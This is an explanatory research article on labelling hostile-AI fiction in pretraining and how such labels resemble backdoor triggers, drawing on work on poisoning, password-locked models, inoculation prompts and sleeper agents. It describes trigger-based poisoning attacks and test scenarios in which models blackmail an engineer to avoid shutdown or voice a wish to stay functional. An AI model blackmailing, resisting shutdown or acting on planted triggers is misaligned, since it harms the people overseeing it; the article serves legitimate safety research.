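# Conditioning labels on fictional AI text as backdoor triggers for gated personas

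## What are conditioning labels, and why put them on stories about AI?

A conditioning label is a token, tag or short phrase that developers attach to training text so that a language model learns to behave differently when the label is present. The label may be a web address, a quality rating or a sentence stating that a post is toxic. In 2025, some researchers proposed extending this method to novels, film scripts and essays in which AI systems turn against people, so that a model could learn what these texts contain without imitating the AI systems in them. The behaviour associated with the label should then appear only when the label is in the model's input. Backdoors, the hidden behaviours that attackers plant in models, have the same structure, so research on them is relevant to whether the proposal is safe.

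### Where a model's expectations about AI come from

Developers make a chatbot in two broad stages. During pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model will continue any document, such as a recipe or a screenplay. During post-training, developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, reinforcing the replies they want. Safety training is the part of post-training that aims at helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.

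To predict text well, a network needs some model of the people in it. For example, to continue a story about two colleagues competing for the same job, it has to represent what each of them wants and would do. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, call these simulated characters personas. In their account, a model learns many personas during pretraining, and post-training mostly selects and refines one, the Assistant. The Assistant is the model's default persona, meaning the one it uses when nobody supplies a special instruction or label.

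Early in post-training the model learns that the Assistant is an AI, which makes everything about AIs in the pretraining text relevant to the Assistant. Much of that text is unflattering; Marks and colleagues name the Terminator and HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They also describe a small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, in which someone began the model's private reasoning with words about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model completed the phrase with making paperclips. Claude's post-training very probably didn't reward that goal, but it is a stock example in writing about AI takeover. The opening words forced the model to name a secret goal, so its answer is evidence about where it draws its material from, but not that it had a hidden aim.

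Better evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), in which Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied invented dilemmas where a model can, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown. In one such test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They think the model, once outside the character that safety training had shaped, fell back on expectations from pretraining, most likely from science fiction. Training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs, none of them about blackmail, lowered the rate of misconduct. Training on a larger set that combined such stories with documents about Anthropic's statement of Claude's values cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. So stories about AI can shift how a model behaves as an AI. But the experiment added good stories without removing bad ones, so it doesn't show how much harm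 the bad ones had done.

### Conditional training

Deleting the offending text can make a model slightly easier to push into harmful answers. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared a model trained only on the text that the paper's classifiers rated safest with one trained on everything. Attacks succeeded 43.8% of the time on the first model and 38.8% on the second. The alternative is to keep the text and label what kind of text it is.

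The idea is older than modern chatbots. A 2019 model called CTRL used codes for the source of a document, but safety researchers usually cite Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. Their method, conditional training, uses an automatic scorer, such as a classifier of toxic language, to rate every sentence in the training data. Sentences that reach a chosen threshold get a "good" token in front of them, and the rest get a "bad" token. The model trains on all the labeled text with the ordinary prediction objective, and so learns which sort of text follows each label. When the trained model is used to generate text, the developer supplies the good token at the start. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a thesis that covers the same work, adds that in the toxicity experiments the researchers set the probability of both tokens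 to zero during generation, which stops the model from writing itself a new label partway through.

Why this should help is easiest to see in a toy case from Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*. Suppose the training text comes from two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. A model without labels has to infer the source from the text so far, and its prediction is a weighted mixture over the possible sources *f*:

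p(next token | text so far) = Σ p(next token | text so far, *f*) × p(*f* | text so far)

Whoever writes the text so far controls the last factor. A few Reddit-like sentences raise the weight on Reddit, and the model starts to write like a Reddit user. If the developer supplies *f* as a label, the last factor drops out and the model predicts from p(next token | text so far, *f*) alone. The same reasoning applies to "helpful assistant" and "hostile machine from a film" as to the two websites, which is why a developer would label fiction about AI.

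Korbak and colleagues' experiments were small even for their time. The models had 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The effect was large, though. The average toxicity score of generated text was 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with conditional training. Filtering was a strong alternative but reduced general capability more on two of the three tasks. Conditional training did not make the models safe against a determined user, since ten rounds of automated search for hostile prompts kept raising the scores with no clear plateau. A reader of the LessWrong forum post on *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* asked whether the results would change at billions of parameters and was told, "We're not sure."

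Later work has mostly settled that doubt in the method's favour, at least for models of up to a few billion parameters. In the same month, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, used plain English labels, choosing at random among three wordings for each class of text. With the non-toxic label in front of the prompt, their 8.3-billion-parameter model was 69.5% less likely than an ordinary model to produce a toxic continuation. Across their smaller models, most of the benefit came from supplying the label, which made the reduction 54 percentage points larger. Google reported using control tokens against toxicity in PaLM 2, a production model, but according to *Dolma* (2024), a paper on open training data, the description had too little detail for others to reproduce the method. Labels that weren't designed for safety can also reduce toxicity.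 *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put web addresses on training documents and got less toxic output by starting generation with Wikipedia's address.

Maini and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on harmful passages in which a tag for potentially unsafe content filled 5% of the positions, and they never put the tag in safe passages. When the model generates text, an algorithm looks one token ahead and discards the half of the candidate continuations that make the tag most probable, using the tag as a warning of unsafe content. After further training on harmless arithmetic problems, attacks succeeded against this model about 8% of the time, compared with about 30% for a model trained with the tag only in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. The timing of the tag may not explain the whole gap, because the full training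 recipe also included rewritten harmful text, refusals and moral lessons, which had brought the rate down to 20% without any tag.

Castillo and colleagues built the most elaborate successor, a 3-billion-parameter model that replaces the two tokens with 844 features describing the upcoming text. These features reach the model through a separate channel that the prompt cannot write to. When an automated adversary searched for prompts that would undo the steering, 92% of the effect survived, compared with 26% for a similar open model steered by ordinary instructions. An attacker able to write into the network's internal layers could still remove most of the features' effect.

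Toxicity is a property of sentences, and a persona is more than that. A gated persona is one that a model shows only, or mostly, when a particular label or cue is in its context. The closest this line of work comes to one is a toy demonstration in LAION's *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*, where document labels alone made a base model act as a helpful chatbot or a very unhelpful one, with no examples of chatbots in the training data.

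### Turner's proposal

The alignment researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), brought these ideas together that March in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. He argued that a model that learns to predict blog posts about how powerful models will have bad goals becomes more likely to adopt bad goals itself. He called this self-fulfilling misalignment, a term that *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) later took up. He wanted laboratories to compare several remedies, including conditional training, in which the developer labels text that carries negative stereotypes of AI, keeps it in the training data, and leaves the label out when deploying the model. The model still learns who HAL 9000 is and how people expect AI to go wrong, but it learns to expect such conduct only where the label appears.

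Korbak and colleagues point out that simple labels add little computation to pretraining, because the scorer that assigns them can be much smaller than the model being trained. But Castillo and colleagues estimate that annotating a full dataset with their richer features would take around half as much computation as pretraining.

Turner also described a variant, which he credits to Alex Cloud, in which the developer leaves the hostile stories unchanged and gives the assistant a new name, a symbol that appears only in stories the developer controls. Unlike the word "AI", the new symbol isn't already associated with a century of stories about robots and rogue computers. Researchers have since tried a new token of this sort in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training.

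Turner's main scheme uses a negative label, which marks unwanted material and is left out by the developer at deployment. Cloud's uses a positive label, which marks the wanted persona and is supplied by the developer at deployment. Korbak and colleagues used both together. With a negative label, safe behaviour depends on the label's absence, so every hostile-AI story that the classifier misses goes into the unlabelled text and can affect the default persona. A positive label does not depend on finding all the bad stories, but the good persona then depends on the label being present, and a model that learns that the new symbol means "an AI" may still apply the old associations to it.

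Commenters on Turner's post raised other objections. One feared that a special token for a good persona would also make it easier to elicit the exact opposite persona, with all the bad traits together. Turner asked for empirical evidence that this happens. Others doubted that a capable model could stay ignorant of deception for long, or that it should, if people want its help in aligning later systems. That objection has force against deleting the text but much less against labelling it, since the model still sees labelled text. Turner replied that he was concerned about whether training on claims that AIs deceive makes the model deceive, not about what it knows about deception.

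Bronson Schoen raised a deeper objection, based on an analysis the post cites. The analysis estimates which training documents contributed most to a given output. For a model's statement that it would prefer to remain functional, the top document was a script featuring HAL 9000, but Schoen pointed out that the second was a scene with no AI, in which an exhausted man faces a snake. If models pick up self-preservation from any tale of survival, a label on AI fiction will gate the portrayal of AI but not the motive to survive. On the other side, fiction about misaligned AI does at least occasionally affect a model's picture of itself. Another commenter quoted Anthropic's report that an early version of Claude 4 sometimes reproduced details from such fictional scenarios, including the name of an invented chicken company, as if they were facts about its own training.

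### Neighbouring ideas from safety research

A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. An attacker might plant one by adding examples to the training data so that a rare phrase triggers harmful answers. A developer who uses a negative label deliberately creates something similar. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledged that a model trained with their method will generate toxic text if someone puts the toxic label in front of a prompt.

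Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. In the best-known case, models trained to answer simple programming requests with insecure code also expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues argue that, because someone who adds security holes unasked is probably malicious, this training makes the model more likely to adopt a malicious Assistant persona whatever the task.

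An inoculation prompt is an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour in such training examples. The developer adds it during training and removes it at deployment. When the user in the training dialogue explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in the school play. A negative label on fiction uses the same approach, because it gives the model a reason for the bad conduct other than the Assistant's own character.

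Most of what researchers know about gated behaviour comes from fine-tuning experiments with backdoors and inoculation prompts, and it applies to labelled fiction in pretraining only by analogy. The safety of the proposal depends on how a gated persona behaves after the developer stops using the label: whether it survives safety training that never shows the label, whether a paraphrase can trigger it or only the exact string, and whether it can appear without any label in contexts that resemble the stories in which the model learned it.

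## In what sense is a conditioning label a backdoor trigger?

A developer who labels fiction about hostile AI builds the same kind of training set as an attacker who plants a backdoor. Each puts a marker in front of some of the text and trains the model on both the marked and unmarked text. The training objective doesn't depend on who chose the marker or why, and in both cases the model learns one distribution of outputs for inputs that contain the marker and another for inputs that don't.

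### The shared structure

Call the marker ℓ, the input *x* and the text that follows it *y*. Let π₁ be the source of the marked text and π₀ the source of the unmarked text. The training set is then

D = {(ℓ + *x*, *y*) : *y* from π₁(*x*)} ∪ {(*x*, *y*) : *y* from π₀(*x*)}

and ordinary next-token training moves the model's p(*y* | ℓ, *x*) towards π₁ and its p(*y* | *x*) towards π₀. In a backdoor attack, π₁ supplies harmful answers and π₀ supplies normal ones. In Turner's proposal, π₁ is the body of stories about hostile AI and π₀ is everything else. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, wrote down almost exactly this set in order to hide a model's abilities from anyone without a password.

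The training data can still differ from backdoor data in ways that affect what the model learns. In a typical backdoor set, the same kinds of question appear with and without the trigger, so only the trigger predicts which answer follows. A film script about a murderous computer is recognisable from its own words, so the model can learn to use those words as a cue alongside the label. Inoculation data differs in another way. *Don't Inoculate Everything*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes the standard method as pairing every training response with the same prompt. With no examples that lack the prompt, the model's behaviour without it depends on its earlier training and on how far the new training generalises.

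### Leakage and narrowness

To say how well a label confines a behaviour, researchers need to measure the behaviour in more than one context. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, give a usable definition. Suppose a developer trains a model in a context *t*, such as a fixed system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) or a label. The behaviour rate in any context *s* is

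B(*s*; *t*) = the average of *z*(*y*) over test inputs and the model's outputs *y* in context *s*

where *z*(*y*) is 1 if the output shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Leakage is the behaviour rate when the label is absent. Narrowness compares the training context with a set *S* of other contexts:

Δ(*t*) = B(*t*; *t*) − (1/|*S*|) Σ B(*s*; *t*), summed over every *s* in *S*

Zhao and colleagues exclude from *S* any prompt that openly requests the behaviour, since a model that plays a villain on request has not leaked anything. If a model shows a hostile persona in 90% of answers with the label and in 10% on average elsewhere, the narrowness is 80 percentage points.

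However, a label can score well on narrowness even when some everyday context switches on the same persona, because the score relies on an average. If one context in twenty brings out the persona 80% of the time and the other nineteen never do, the average rises by only 4 points. A score near zero is also ambiguous, because the behaviour may appear everywhere or nowhere.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) use a stricter comparison for leakage in *How to train your model organism*. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known flaw so that they can test methods for finding it. Wang, Bau and Wallace argue that a high behaviour rate with the trigger does not rule out leakage, because the model may have learned to give the target output every time. They therefore also measure the rate on inputs from which they have removed only the trigger. In one of their medical examples, the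 flaw is a bias towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, and the paired case descriptions differ only in whether the trigger appears. The equivalent test for a conditioning label runs the same prompts with and without the label. It also needs a comparison model that was not trained on the labelled text, since that text may not be the cause of some hostile answers.

### What a better labeller does

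To see how the label divides the training text, suppose a developer has 1,000,000 documents about AI, of which 200,000 (20%) show hostile AI. An automatic labeller catches 90% of the hostile documents and wrongly marks 5% of the others. It therefore labels 180,000 hostile documents and 40,000 harmless ones, so about 82% of the labelled set is hostile. The unlabelled set contains 780,000 documents, of which 20,000, or about 2.6%, are hostile.

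The odds that a labelled document is hostile equal the original odds multiplied by the rate at which the labeller marks hostile text, divided by the rate at which it wrongly marks harmless text. Here that is 1/4 × 90/5, or 4.5 to 1. For unlabelled documents, the original odds are multiplied by 10/95, the rate at which the labeller misses hostile text divided by the rate at which it correctly leaves harmless text unmarked. Improving the labeller raises the odds for labelled documents and lowers them for unlabelled ones.

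| Labeller (invented figures) | Hostile share of labelled text | Hostile share of unlabelled text |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly marks 5% | 82% | 2.6% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly marks 1% | 96% | 0.25% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly marks 20% | 55% | 0.3% |

So a more accurate labeller makes the default persona cleaner but also makes the label a stronger trigger. The last row suggests a way to weaken this link. If the developer labels generously, the unlabelled text stays almost as clean, while the label becomes a much weaker sign of hostility. The drawback is that 160,000 harmless documents about AI now carry the label, and the default persona might have learned something good from them.

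These figures are shares of text, so a model trained on unlabelled text that is 2.6% hostile won't necessarily act hostile 2.6% of the time. Its output also depends on the rest of the input. The documents the labeller misses are probably not a random sample. A labeller is more likely to catch a story about a robot uprising than one about a charming assistant that quietly misleads its owner, so the text it misses may teach the subtler kinds of misconduct.

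### Labels, backdoors, passwords and inoculation prompts

Password-locked models are the clearest example of a trigger that researchers install on purpose. Greenblatt and colleagues trained a model to imitate a strong model when the password appeared at both the start and end of the prompt, and a weak model otherwise. Their default password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In the weak examples, 20% of prompts had no password and 80% had a wrong one, such as a string of digits or a remark about swordfish, which taught the model that an odd sentence around the problem wasn't enough. Using other passwords changed the models' accuracy very little, so in this setting the sentence got its function from training, and its ordinary meaning contributed little.

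| Trigger | Who knows it | Does it have a meaning? | Who can insert it | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning label | The developer, and anyone who finds out | A phrase does; a new token gets its meaning from training | Anyone who can write to the model's input, unless the developer blocks it | The persona in the labelled text |
| Attacker's backdoor | The attacker | Often none, but it can be an ordinary request | The attacker, or a user by accident | The harmful behaviour the attacker chose |
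| Password | The experimenters | None that bears on the task | Anyone who has the password | Full ability at a task |
| Inoculation prompt | The developer | Yes, it asks for the unwanted behaviour | Anyone who can write the model's instructions | The unwanted trait in the training examples |

Who can insert the label depends heavily on its form. Any user can type an English phrase. A company that runs the model on its own servers can refuse to turn typed text into a special token, and Castillo and colleagues went further by passing their features through a channel that the prompt can't reach. Neither protection works once the model's weights are released, because whoever runs the model then controls every input to it.

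The table's entry on accidental users comes from an attack demonstrated in *Watch Out for Your Guidance on Generation!* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which used generation conditions as triggers. A generation condition is a request about the form of an answer, such as asking for it to be short, in French or in the active voice. Users make such requests all the time, so the victims supply the trigger themselves. The attacker can only slip examples into someone else's fine-tuning data and never touches the finished model.

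When 5% of the training data was poisoned and the trigger was a length limit, GPT-3.5-turbo complied with harmful requests 92.9% of the time, Llama-3-8B 84.2% and Mistral-7B 94.0%. Without the length limit, all three models complied less than 4% of the time. When He and colleagues tested two older attacks that rely on fixed wording with equally varied requests, neither exceeded 57.2%, even with twice as much poisoned data. Translating the user's message into Chinese and back, a standard way to destroy a fixed trigger, reduced one older attack's success rate from 34.8% to 2.8%, but reduced the new attack's only from 94.3% to 88.0%.

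The models had learned to respond to a category of request, and they still responded when the request was translated. A label in plain English may work similarly, especially if the developer varies its wording, as Prabhumoye and colleagues did with their toxicity labels. A film student who asks for help with a story about a hostile AI could then write something close to the label without knowing it exists. This is an inference from attacks that planted their categories during fine-tuning, not pretraining.

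### Does the meaning of the label matter?

Researchers disagree about how much the meaning of an inoculation prompt contributes to its effect. In a toy experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff et al., 2025), every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt described the model as always speaking Spanish, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once the prompt was removed. Only the trait described in the prompt failed to carry over, which is hard to explain if the prompt's meaning was irrelevant.

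In an online discussion of inoculation prompting, one commenter argued that two mechanisms can produce what looks like inoculation. In genuine inoculation, the prompt gives the model a reason for the bad behaviour, so a random string or a request to behave well would not work in its place. Skills the model learns with the prompt present should carry over to conversations without it. In what the commenter called fake inoculation, the prompt is an arbitrary trigger. A random string would work just as well, and the model shows both the skills and the bad behaviour only when the trigger is present.

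The commenter's example was an experiment by Alex Cloud, who trained a model to act maliciously only when an inoculation prompt was present. The model was not generally misaligned without the prompt, but with it the model was more misaligned than one trained on the same malicious data with no prompt. A random string worked about as well as the inoculation prompt. The proposed explanation was that the model had split in two, and the half activated by the prompt had trained only on malicious data. Someone else in the discussion objected that an arbitrary switch can't explain why Tan and colleagues' model still learned to write insecure code without the prompt, and guessed that both mechanisms contribute about equally in that case.

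The difference matters for Turner's proposal, which keeps the stories in the data so that the model still knows what they contain. If the label works through its meaning, the model should be able to use that knowledge in ordinary conversations. If it works as an arbitrary switch, some of the knowledge may be available only with the label. Labeling the stories would then have a similar drawback to deleting them, and would also install a trigger.

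*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) looks for both mechanisms in seven setups taken from earlier papers. It calls a behaviour conditionalized to a pattern if the model shows it much more strongly with the pattern than with varied prompts that lack it, which is what narrowness means here. Most of the setups had a trait to keep, such as answering in French, and a trait to suppress, such as being playful. The paper compares a fixed inoculation prompt with many rewordings of it (several thousand where the dataset was large enough) and with irrelevant sentences such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." If only a prompt's meaning mattered, the sentence about Venus should have no effect on either trait.

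Irrelevant sentences suppressed some traits strongly in one setup and moderately in four. They didn't suppress the traits in the test with Spanish and capitals, where they made the traits spread better to new topics. The remaining setup, a coding task, was inconclusive. Fixed inoculation prompts also weakened the trait that the researchers wanted to keep in six of the seven setups, though not in two variants where that trait was citing sources.

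In the French setup, which had about 10,000 training examples, a fixed request for playfulness suppressed the French along with the playfulness. Using thousands of rewordings of the request brought back most of the French and only a little of the playfulness. Rewording worked less well in the three setups about emergent misalignment, where it undid much or all of the protection. Training under the model's standard system prompt and testing under "You are a helpful assistant" was also enough to lower measured misalignment, even though neither prompt has anything to do with misconduct.

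Riché and Warncke qualify this claim. Each data point comes from a single training run on a fairly weak model, and several of the inoculation prompts instructed the model to do exactly what it was being trained to do, which leaves it little to learn. They also had trouble reproducing two of the original setups. In a persuasion task, their untrained model scored about 0.32, compared with about 0.08 in the original paper. They think inoculation is mostly genuine when it works well, and that arbitrary conditioning accounts for a share of the effect that varies by setup and that they couldn't measure.

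That mixture is consistent with *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, which found that similar wording only partly predicted which prompts would bring back a suppressed behaviour. Prompts were more likely to bring it back when they put the network into an internal state like the one the inoculation prompt had produced. A label's meaning, form and position all influence that state. A developer who picks a meaningless token should therefore still expect it to gate the persona, and should check whether it has gated the knowledge too.

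### Is it wise to install a trigger on purpose?

The best argument for a deliberate trigger is that the developer knows what it is. A test team can put the label into thousands of prompts, measure the persona it triggers and compute the leakage, and the operator can keep the label out of the deployed model's prompts. A model trained on the hostile stories without labels may still have triggers, because models trained on mixed data can associate bad behaviour with incidental features that nobody has recorded. Riché and Warncke's two bland system prompts are a mild case of this.

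I find that argument persuasive only for what it covers.

Testing a known label doesn't reveal unknown ones, and a developer who publishes the weights can no longer withhold any label from users. The developer also can't count on later safety training to remove the behavior a label triggers, because the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al.) persisted through such training.

The main objection, raised by the commenter aggliu under Turner's post, is the worry that a special token for a good persona would also make its opposite accessible as a single package. This is called the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games. Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* presented the general claim in 2023 that training a model to have a good property can make the opposite property easier to elicit.

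When TurnTrout asked for evidence, aggliu pointed to emergent misalignment. Those experiments show that bad traits can arrive together, but not that a token for good behaviour makes them easier to reach. Testing that would require training two models that differ only in the token and attacking both.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, offer a mathematical argument instead. They treat a model's output distribution as a weighted product of component distributions, which one can loosely call personas:

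P(*o*) ∝ Π Pᵢ(*o*)^βᵢ, with weights βᵢ that sum to one

Suppose training raises the weight of the good persona, Luigi, by δ, while a constraint keeps the model's overall output within a distance ε of where it was. Let *v* stand for a persona's log-probabilities, centred so that their average under P is zero. If Waluigi is the only component opposed to Luigi, and no other component that agrees with Luigi loses weight, then to a first approximation

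increase in Waluigi's weight ≥ (δ‖*v*_Luigi‖² − ε‖*v*_Luigi‖) / |⟨*v*_Waluigi, *v*_Luigi⟩|

The right-hand side is positive when ε is smaller than δ‖*v*_Luigi‖. If training pushes strongly towards Luigi but the output can change only slightly, something else must offset that push.

This result depends heavily on its conditions. Waluigi needn't grow if a reduction in other well-behaved components provides the offset. The bound also concerns weights inside a model whose overall output has barely changed, and a larger weight doesn't necessarily mean that users can easily elicit the persona. Lee and colleagues describe the analysis as a theoretical baseline and don't claim that its components correspond to identifiable personas in a trained network.

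Their framework also gives some support to the other side, because they prove that bringing out the bad persona and then suppressing it can reduce misconduct more than only reinforcing the good persona, under the same limit on how much the model may change. A negative label would be a convenient way for a developer to bring out the bad persona.

Cloud's experiment comes closest to direct evidence of the package problem for negative labels. The gated behaviour was worse than the behaviour the same data produced without a gate. The labeller example suggests why this could also happen with fiction, since labelling raised the hostile share of the text that defines the gated persona from 20% to 82%. But Cloud's model learned from malicious fine-tuning data, whereas a pretraining label would be applied to novels and film scripts that also contain human heroes, narrators and well-behaved machines.

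## How does training tie a persona to a label?

The closest thing to a gated persona built in pretraining is the benevolent one in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026), which was in the training data from the first step. A generator model read each chosen web document up to a random point and wrote a short first-person comment, guided by a 35-article constitution on matters such as honesty, harm and autonomy. The researchers inserted the comment at that point, after a special assistant token. They did this for 51.4 million documents, about 10% of the total, but the comments averaged only 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text. They later trained the models on chat dialogues in which the same token opened every assistant turn, so the token works as a positive label.

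Several details of the design make the token the only reliable sign that the persona is about to speak. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half harmless, so the persona didn't become associated with toxic subjects. The comments appeared at random points, so their position couldn't be predicted. The researchers also blocked the rest of each document from drawing on the comment, so the label has no influence after the comment ends. Labelled stories about hostile AI can't easily balance harmful and harmless text in this way, because they share a subject.

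The classifier that picked out the harmful half was inaccurate. When a stronger model re-rated 975 documents that the classifier had given its worst rating, it agreed on only 2.7% of them and rated 61% benign. These errors matter little for a positive label, because a comment on harmless text also teaches the persona. But a negative label assigned by the same classifier would mostly have marked harmless text.

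### Keeping the label out of the loss

Pretraining adjusts a network to reduce its loss, which is a sum of penalties for giving the actual next token a low probability. Minder and colleagues dropped the penalty at one kind of position:

loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over every position *t* except the label's

The label is still in the context when the model predicts the comment, so the model learns what follows the label, but it is not trained to predict the label itself. Training even lowers the label's probability, because raising the probability of the correct token at any position lowers the probability of all the others, and the label is never the correct token.

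If the label stayed in the loss, the model would learn how often it occurs, here about once in 10,000 tokens. After writing the label, the model would continue in the persona's voice. That does little harm when the persona is benevolent, but suppose a developer puts a negative label at the start of hostile-AI stories, and one document in 500 carries it. The model would then start roughly one new document in 500 with the label and continue with hostile fiction, without anyone typing the trigger. Korbak and colleagues' remedy is to block the labels during generation, which depends on whoever runs the generation software, while leaving the label out of the loss affects the weights.

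Developers also have more ordinary reasons to leave labels out of the loss. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* computed the loss on document tokens only, because training on the web addresses slightly hurt performance. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on an open model, the developers put a readable string before each training example, giving its type, language, domain and source. They first trained the model to predict these strings, which gave it practice at writing its own labels. They later stopped, on the hypothesis that the model had by then learned to use the strings.

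Minder and colleagues applied the exclusion only in pretraining, and their later chat training counts the header of the assistant's turn in the loss. The exclusion also does little to stop the model from writing a label made of ordinary English words, since the model learns to write those words from other text.

### How exact is a pretrained gate?

Minder and colleagues call the link between the pretrained character and the finished assistant *persona binding*, and their evidence about what produces it changed between two versions of the work. In a preliminary study, they gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model standard chat training and then attacked it with prompts meant to elicit harmful answers. When the chat data used the assistant token from pretraining, attacks succeeded about 60% less often than against a comparison model that had never seen the comments. When the chat data used a different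 token, attacks succeeded slightly more often than against the comparison model, which suggested that the persona responded only to the exact token from pretraining.

The final paper mostly withdraws that conclusion. Working with a 3-billion-parameter model, the researchers changed the token and the chat data separately and measured how much more each change helped the persona model than an ordinary model. Matching the token had only a small effect. The gain depended mainly on whether the assistant's answers in the chat data resembled the comments from pretraining. The generator that wrote those comments also wrote the answers in the matching data, with the same constitution in its instructions, and the answers cited the constitution's articles.

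The benefit was clearest on moral dilemmas with a risky option. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in a life-saving drug trial and must decide whether to report them or hide them so that patients keep the drug. When both models had the matching chat training, the persona model chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model. The preliminary study's main comparison, which used the team's own chat data, found a 63% reduction in attack success, but the absolute drop was small, from roughly 5% to 1.7%.

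Before chat training, the researchers tested the models in plain text, without a chat format, to see whether the persona appeared without the assistant token. The persona model chose the risky option only 2.8 points less often than the ordinary model. On questions about the constitution, it scored 52.1% against the ordinary model's 49.3%, a gap that could easily be chance. The persona may have had little effect on unlabelled text, or the model may not yet have been able to apply the persona's values to such questions, with or without the label. Asking the same questions after the assistant token would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't include that test.

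The finished chat models, however, largely kept the persona's values without the trained chat format. The researchers replaced that format with a plain transcript that opened with five factual questions and answers and marked the speakers with ordinary words. Resistance to attacks collapsed in every model, including the ordinary ones, so refusals depended on the exact format. Answers to the dilemmas and the constitution questions barely changed. This is encouraging for a positive label, since the persona's values survive without the token. If a negative label behaved the same way, withholding the token from users would not stop them from reaching the persona. But by this stage the chat training had attached the persona to the whole assistant, so the result is only weak evidence about a gated persona that the developer never uses.

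There is good evidence that the assistant draws on what the model learned behind the token. The researchers removed every chat example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then gave the model prompts that called for it. On average, the persona model still cited the missing articles at 21% of its usual rate, while the ordinary model never cited them.

Grammatical person also mattered. In experiments with the smaller model, third-person comments did little better on the constitution questions than no comments. Most novels describe their AIs in the third person, so a label on a novel may attach more firmly to the narrator's voice than to the hostile AI's, whereas in a script or transcript the AI has its own lines. Nobody has checked whether grammatical person has the same effect in fiction.

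Timing made a large difference to values. Models that saw the same comments only in a final stage of pretraining did 19 points worse on the dilemmas than models that saw them throughout. The gap was only about 4 points at the smaller scale, so small experiments may understate the effect of early labels. Late exposure was just as good or better for resistance to attacks.

After further training on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material, all the models did worse on values, but those with early comments kept their lead. The early comments did not preserve resistance to attacks. The success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%.

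### A new name for the assistant

Cloud's variant of Turner's proposal gives the assistant a name with no history. Geodesic Research, which produced *Alignment Pretraining*, has tried it. Working with a fiction project called Hyperstition, it assembled 28,872 stories about a virtuous being whose name was a new special token. The stories averaged about 12,000 tokens each and totaled 346 million. The being followed a list of constitutional principles and appeared in many countries, periods and conflicts, often as a supporting character. The researchers added the stories to the midtraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. They then told the model in the prompt that it was this being and asked it to choose between aligned and misaligned actions in dilemmas about AI.

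The model trained on the stories chose the misaligned action less often than a model trained on unfiltered text. The researchers took this as some evidence that a persona other than "AI assistant" can acquire good tendencies of its own. The comparison is weak, however, because they had also filtered most discussion of AI out of the first model's training text. In the main experiments, filtering alone lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 31%.

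The stories did much worse than the project's main synthetic data, which consisted of short, dense documents about how an AI behaves in a particular high-stakes situation and why. *Alignment Pretraining* suggests that fiction uses too many tokens on plot, scenery and other characters. It also points out that the researchers wrote the dense documents about the same kinds of scenario as the test questions. A model of this size may also be unable to apply lessons from low-stakes stories to high-stakes decisions. A fair test would generate both kinds of text from the same source material. The researchers recommend this but didn't do it.

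The new token was probably not the main problem, because another set of stories in the same trial used no special name and also did much worse than the dense documents. That set had more than twice as many tokens and consisted of public-domain fiction rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. If training on hostile fiction is equally inefficient, a label on that fiction would gate a weaker persona, but there would also be less harm for the label to prevent.

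### When the labels stop before training does

A developer who uses a negative label wants the model to work normally without it. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* reports that a 1.6-billion-parameter model did badly without labels when every document in its training had begun with a web address. On a set of hard school science questions, it scored 28.8%, against 42.7% for a model trained normally. The paper's remedy, called MeCo, uses addresses for the first 90% of training and plain documents for the last 10%. This raised average performance without labels slightly above that of the normally trained model.

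The association with the labels persisted through this label-free phase of 16 billion tokens. Afterwards, putting a web address in front of the prompt still changed how the model performed. On a test of common-sense questions, it scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content. Made-up addresses, such as one for an imaginary fact quiz, also helped, though they barely helped a normally trained model.

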